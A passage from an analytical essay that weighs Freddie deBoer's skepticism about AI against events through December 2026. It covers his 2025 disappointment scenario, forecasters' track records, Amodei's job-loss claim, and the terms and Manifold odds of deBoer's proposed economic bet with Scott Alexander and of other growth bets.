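Others share his doubts about the rest. Newport, in *Superintelligence Is a Fairy Tale but Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, says that nobody has any idea how to build superintelligent machines and that enlarging language models will not be nearly enough. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, liken writers who expect AGI to transform everything to alchemists with a universal solvent. Newport is right that nobody has a design, but people who believe AI will improve itself expect it to do much of the designing, so the lack of a human blueprint would not surprise them. They and the skeptics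 disagree about whether research skill of the kind that *TasteVal* measures can find the ideas needed to build superintelligence, and nobody has shown either way.

### The 2025 scenario after the fact

In the footnote to *The Rage of the AI Guy*, deBoer tells a story in eight parts and an epilogue about how AI might disappoint. He calls the story only plausible, so a wrong detail is not a failed prediction. It is still his most specific account of such a disappointment, and by December 2026 events had tested much of it.

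The technical parts of what deBoer imagined have been the least accurate. He imagined that good training data would run short, that extra computing power would stop helping and that chatbots would level off. The loss figures show the opposite. He also imagined specialized systems beating general ones in science, law and medicine. The mammography software, a specialized system, gives him some support in medicine, but a general-purpose model solved the open problem in May.

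Adoption has not stalled in programming. Willison (2026) quotes the engineer Charity Majors, who says that in 2025 code went from slow and expensive to "effectively free and instant". Paul Taylor, a professor of health informatics, writes in the London Review of Books that people have only recently begun to rely on coding tools. In its summary of Taylor, *The advance of vibe coding* describes AI moving from snippets to building, testing and maintaining whole systems. The AI companies' revenue has also grown quickly. It is less clear whether adoption has stalled in finance, legal work and compliance, which deBoer named as poor fits because of their high stakes.

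It is not yet clear whether human review will be a lasting limit or a temporary one, and the answer may differ between fields. Lean has removed most of the human checking from formal proof. Ronacher's closed inbox suggests that human review still slows work on ordinary software.

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, following Florida in June (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, October 2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, especially for children. DeBoer had expected legal pressure to come mainly from privacy rules, transparency requirements and copyright. He may still be right that many small legal burdens will together slow AI, but so far the suits have not visibly slowed the release of new models.

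Markets have fallen but not collapsed. *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (24/7 Wall St., December 2026) reports that an index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Investors were worried about financing and returns on AI spending, which fits deBoer's scenario. They were also worried that the Democrats' midterm victory would slow the construction of data centers, according to *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (Reuters, November 2026). In deBoer's scenario, investors lose confidence because the technology stops improving, but the technology is still improving. The summary of Taylor even lists a collapse in software companies' share prices among the effects of AI's advances.

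He was closest to right about the public mood. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast and only 8% said too slowly. *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026), an episode of Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, a podcast Bender co-hosts, says voters widely rejected AI boosters and new data centers in the November elections. His revival of craftsmanship has at least some followers. In *Why We're Banning AI*, Current Affairs commits to remaining "handmade" and urges readers to demand the same of other publications.

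But the hostility is somewhat different from the kind he described, in which people tire of a disappointing product and turn it into a joke. People who thought AI was a dud would have little reason to say it was developing too fast. Dislike also goes along with heavy use. At the Berlin conference, Theocharis saw speakers criticize language models to loud applause from an audience in which many people had Claude Code open on their screens.

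DeBoer has effectively withdrawn the limit that the epilogue set on coding assistants. In 2025 he called most of what the models could do "tricks". By 2026 he was writing that they had "achieved mastery" over code, images, music and prose, which is hard to reconcile with his earlier view that any unpredictable error makes a tool unfit for serious work. His view of how the models work has not changed, and the same essay refers to "a model that autocompletes code". He now puts less emphasis on what the models cannot do and more on his argument that the world already had enough of what they make.

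## The labs' forecasts, job losses and the proposed bet

### Who gains from the forecasts

Many of the boldest forecasts come from people who run AI companies, and deBoer thinks their financial interest is a reason to doubt them. For example, he accuses Sam Altman and others of weakening the definition of AGI to protect share prices, and he calls anyone who fails to see this "profoundly naive".

OpenAI's 2018 charter can be used to partly test that charge. Its definition of AGI was written before the company had a chatbot to sell, and it is still demanding. If OpenAI announced AGI with a system that fell short of that definition, anyone could check. Some of what deBoer sees as lowering the bar also comes from a disagreement about the original standard, because he associates AGI with sentience, which the charter's definition does not include.

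DeBoer criticizes journalists just as harshly. Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, who host the New York Times podcast Hard Fork, regularly interview people with money in AI. DeBoer says that nearly all the academics they invite also gain if the public thinks AI is valuable, and he likens relying on such guests to taking the word of PepsiCo's chief executive on Mountain Dew. He also says that the podcasters Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson have had only AI maximalists on their shows. He is wrong about Klein, who interviewed Gary Marcus, one of the best-known critics of language models, in January 2023.

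Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is an awkward case for this argument because he often warns people about AI. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026) describes Amodei's January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, as a warning about imminent risks. An executive who calls his own product dangerous invites regulation, although he also tells investors that it is powerful.

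A financial interest is a good reason to look for evidence from someone else, but it doesn't show that a forecast is wrong. *A response to Freddie deBoer on AI hype*, a post on the forum The Motte, accuses deBoer of "Bulverism", C. S. Lewis's word for explaining why people hold a mistaken belief without first showing that it is mistaken. The criticism is fair of this argument, but not of deBoer's work as a whole, which includes plenty of others.

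In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions. He found that AI company executives had been slightly too optimistic, so deBoer is right about the direction of their error. But AI experts had expected too little, and the general public and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) had expected even less and missed by the most. Superforecasters thought the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic would reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, and Todd counted $100 billion by July. Someone who had heavily discounted the executives' forecasts because of their self-interest would have been further from the truth than someone who had believed them.

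Todd's scoring mostly covers what models can do and what customers pay for them, whereas deBoer's doubts are mainly about AI's effects on everyone else. The revenue contradicts his 2025 scenario, in which revenue "has lagged", but $100 billion is only about 0.3% of America's roughly $30 trillion GDP, and some of the money comes from abroad. An executive could forecast sales and test scores almost correctly and still predict job losses far too early.

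### What Amodei said about jobs

In its summary of a February 2026 interview with deBoer, TBPN Digest attributes to Amodei the claim that half of all jobs will disappear within a couple of years. Amodei's forecast, as Newport reports it in *Why Isn’t AI Taking Our Jobs?*, covered only half of *entry-level white-collar* jobs. Amodei told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of them within one to five years and push unemployment to between 10% and 20%.

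The missing words make a large difference. If entry-level office jobs are 15% of all jobs, unemployment starts at 4%, and nobody who loses a job finds another, then losing half of those entry-level jobs would raise unemployment to about 11%. Losing half of all jobs would raise it to 52%.

Even the narrower forecast was bold, and the early end of its range passed in May 2026. The best evidence for it so far concerns young workers. Using American payroll records, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (August 2025) that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work since late 2022. That is far less than the half Amodei forecast, but it is in the group where he said losses would come.

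Newport quotes Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, as predicting in February 2026 that AI would reach "human-level performance on most if not all professional tasks" within 12 to 18 months, which means by August 2027. Suleyman's forecast is about what AI will be able to do, so he could be right even if most professionals still have their jobs by then. Newport also reports that some industry leaders, including Altman, have begun to pull back from talk of automation.

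### Moving dates

DeBoer thinks this kind of retreat is typical. According to TBPN Digest, he accuses AI's promoters of motte-and-bailey rhetoric, in which they make an extravagant claim and fall back on a modest one when challenged. His main example is Alexander, who, by deBoer's account, turned down a three-year bet on the economy and proposed ten years instead. Alexander doesn't discuss the bet in his June list of opinions.

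Even if deBoer's account is accurate, a ten-year term was not a retreat for Alexander, who had never predicted an upheaval by 2029. In 2025 he helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances extremely fast, but he points out that he said at the time there was only about a 20% chance of things going that quickly. In the scenario he considers most likely, AI is well on the way to taking over half of all jobs by February 2036, when a ten-year bet would end. DeBoer disputes that forecast, so ten years would have been a better test of their disagreement.

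The charge fits the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, somewhat better. Alexander (2026), in *Links For February 2026*, reports that the project's updated model moved most of its dates back by three to five years, a big change in less than a year, and made the early 2030s the most likely time for AGI.

Alexander blames part of the confusion on the difference between the most likely date and the median. The project's published scenarios use the most likely year for each development, but people who ask for a forecast often hear the median, the date by which the development is as likely as not to have happened. In one of the new forecasts, an AI that can automate coding is most likely to arrive in 2027 or 2028, but the median is 2029 or 2030. The median is later because a development could arrive long after its most likely year but not long before it. Readers who hear one date and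 then the other may think the forecaster has backed down.

That doesn't account for the whole shift, and Alexander doesn't say it does. He thinks the group redid its calculations and published the result. Honest forecasters should do this, and it would be motte-and-bailey only if the group later returned to the bolder claim. Still, if the expected date of AGI keeps slipping by several years every year, deBoer's comparison with failed prophecies will look much stronger.

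In a January essay quoted by Lockwood, Amodei sets another deadline, saying that AI may be only one or two years from building its own next generation without human help. He also describes AI's progress as smooth once one looks past the ups and downs. Lockwood compares this to the way people have reinterpreted Moore's law, the old rule about how fast computer chips improve, so that it still appears to hold. The claim about self-building AI has a date, though, so it will be fairly easy to judge in January 2028.

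### The terms of the wager

DeBoer offered Alexander a $5,000 bet that the American economy would still be "normal" on February 14, 2029. In the passage Kling quotes, deBoer says economic terms are "more-or-less objective and measurable". He argues that if AI is about to revolutionize everything, the data should show widespread job losses, an explosion in productivity, collapsing pay for knowledge workers or an extreme concentration of wealth.

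He set 17 conditions and said he would lose if any one of them failed. Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* reproduces them all. Manifold is a prediction market where people bet play money on questions, and an answer's price serves as an estimate of its probability. Traders bet on each condition separately in *Will the US economy still be "normal"*, also on Manifold. The table gives seven of the conditions, the steady yearly change that would just reach each limit, and the odds in April 2026.

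| What deBoer needs on February 14, 2029 | Steady yearly change that reaches the limit | Odds that it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment no higher than 18% | – | 89% |
| Real GDP between 30% below and 35% above its February 2026 level | −11% or +10.5% | 86% |
| Output per hour up by no more than 20% over three years, and no more than 8% in any one year | +6.3% | 78% |
| S&P 500 between 60% below and 225% above its February 2026 level | −26% or +48% | 87% |
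| Jobs in professional and business services down by no more than 35% | −13% | 87% |
| Combined jobs of software developers, accountants, lawyers, consultants and writers down by no more than 45% | −18% | 85% |
| No occupational category has lost half its jobs | −21% | 71% |

The other ten conditions limit changes in such things as inflation, profit margins, programmers' pay and inequality.

None of the conditions mentions AI, so a war or a pandemic could cost deBoer the bet. In a comment under Kling's post, he says he found it hard to set limits that only AI would break. He chose 18% for unemployment partly because the rate had reached 15% a few years earlier for reasons that had nothing to do with AI. (TBPN Digest attributes the 15% to the 2008 financial crisis. Unemployment peaked at about 10% after that crisis and reached nearly 15% in April 2020, during the pandemic.)

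### What the wager would prove

These limits are so wide that deBoer could win in an economy that nobody would call normal, with unemployment at 17% or output growing by 10% a year. His limit on productivity is especially generous. By Gordon's figures, output per hour grew by 2.82% a year between 1920 and 1970, in the middle of what deBoer considers the greatest transformation in history. Three years at that rate add up to 8.7%, less than half of what the wager allows, so the period when most American households got electricity and cars would have counted as normal by this measure.

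DeBoer could also collect his $5,000 if Amodei's forecast, which he ridicules, came true. Most of Amodei's range for unemployment is below the bet's limit of 18%. If a third of the jobs in law, accounting, software and the other listed professions are entry-level, losing half of those would reduce total employment in the professions by about 17%, and deBoer allows 45%.

DeBoer could also lose the bet even if the economy stays as ordinary as he expects. The most likely cause is the condition that no "occupational category" may lose half its jobs, because he didn't say how broad a category he meant. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) sorts workers into 23 major groups and, at the finest level, 867 occupations. If each group or occupation had an independent 0.1% chance of losing half its jobs within three years, the chance of at least one doing so would be 2% for the major groups but 58% for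 the detailed occupations. Manifold's traders argued over which reading was right, and one named interpreters and translators as an occupation already vulnerable to AI. Kling worried about some tiny category shrinking from 200,000 jobs to 100,000. In *zeshen’s Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, zeshen sided with deBoer on every condition except this one.

A change in how jobs are classified could also halve a category without anyone losing a job. One trader pointed out that the BLS had expected healthcare support jobs to grow by 23% between 2014 and 2024, and that they had grown by 88%. Much of that growth came from a revision that moved personal care aides into the category.

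Under the stock market condition, deBoer could also lose the bet because he was right about the AI bubble. His 2025 scenario includes a collapse in AI stocks, and he would lose if that collapse pulled the S&P 500 down by more than 60%.

If the bet's seventeen conditions were independent and each had a 90% chance of holding, they would all hold only 17% of the time (0.9^17). Multiplying Manifold's actual odds gives 8%. Yet in February 2026 its traders gave deBoer a 61% chance of winning the whole bet. They must think the conditions tend to hold or fail together, which makes sense, since an upheaval big enough to cause 18% unemployment would probably break several other limits too. The overall chance also can't be higher than that of the least likely condition, which was 71% in April. So most of the risk to deBoer seems to come from the vague wording about job categories and from productivity.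 All these odds are rough, because traders have little reason to tie up play money for three years to correct a slightly wrong price.

Kling, an economist, also gives deBoer about a 60% chance. But he expects many or all of the limits to break within six to eight years, and says that in that case "skepticism is the wrong place to stand".

At 61%, an even-money bet would have cost Alexander $1,100 on average, so he could have refused it without doubting his own forecast. He might still have lost if AGI came early, because of the diffusion gap. If AGI arrived at the end of 2027, the bet would end about 14 months later, when many companies might still be deciding what to buy. DeBoer could then be right that the economy looked normal, even if Alexander was right that the machines could do most office work.

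### The economy so far

The figures so far are nowhere near deBoer's limits. Unemployment was a little over 4% at the end of 2025. In October 2025, researchers at the Yale Budget Lab reported finding no clear disruption of the overall American labor market in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Their result is compatible with the losses among young workers in exposed occupations, who are a small part of the workforce.

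Productivity is the figure to watch. TBPN Digest reports that it grew 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the previous decade's average of 1.4%. Three years at 2.7% would add up to 8.3%, well within the wager's limit of 20%. But if that rate lasted for decades, it would nearly match the growth rate from 1920 to 1970, and deBoer would need to rethink his argument that progress has slowed. One good year doesn't show that this is happening, so he is right to be cautious.

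He is also right to be wary when companies blame AI for job cuts. An executive may prefer that explanation to admitting that the company hired too many people or planned badly. Layoff announcements are therefore weak evidence of AI's effect on employment, and payroll records are better evidence.

His other argument from the data is less convincing. He says that growth in productivity and GDP is now about the same as in the mid-1990s, before the internet and smartphones spread, and concludes that neither technology changed it. But this comparison leaves out the years from 1994 to 2004, when computers and the internet raised productivity growth. Growth then slowed again, but workers still produce more per hour than they would have without that decade's gains.

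### Bets with longer deadlines

Other people have made bets that avoid some of these problems. In August 2026 the economist Benjamin Moll, the philosopher William MacAskill and three others agreed on one. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if American real GDP per person rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a single year, at any time up to the end of 2033. His side staked $60,000 against $240,000 from Moll's.

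This bet depends on one number from one named government series. It measures growth from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count, which deals with the kind of accident that worried deBoer. The terms also cover what happens if the government revises its figures or stops publishing them, and they count only human beings as population.

At four to one, MacAskill's side breaks even if the chance of such growth is 20%, so its members can take the bet while thinking that they will probably lose. They may want better odds than their beliefs alone would justify, because an extra $40,000 might not matter much to them in a world that had suddenly become so rich. The bar is also extremely high, since the American economy last grew by more than 15% in a year during the Second World War. In the scenario Alexander considers most likely, output takes off only in the late 2030s, so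 MacAskill's side would lose even if that scenario came true.

The economist Bryan Caplan has made a bet with a deadline late enough to cover that scenario. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, he offers $5,000 against the prediction that AI will change the world economy dramatically, for better or worse, by the end of 2044. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, expects such a change but isn't sure whether it will be good or bad. Caplan thinks AI will be like electricity or the internet and take decades to have its full effect. Electricity's surge in productivity came about 40 years after the first power stations. If AI took as long after ChatGPT, the transformation would come in the 2060s and Caplan would win his bet.
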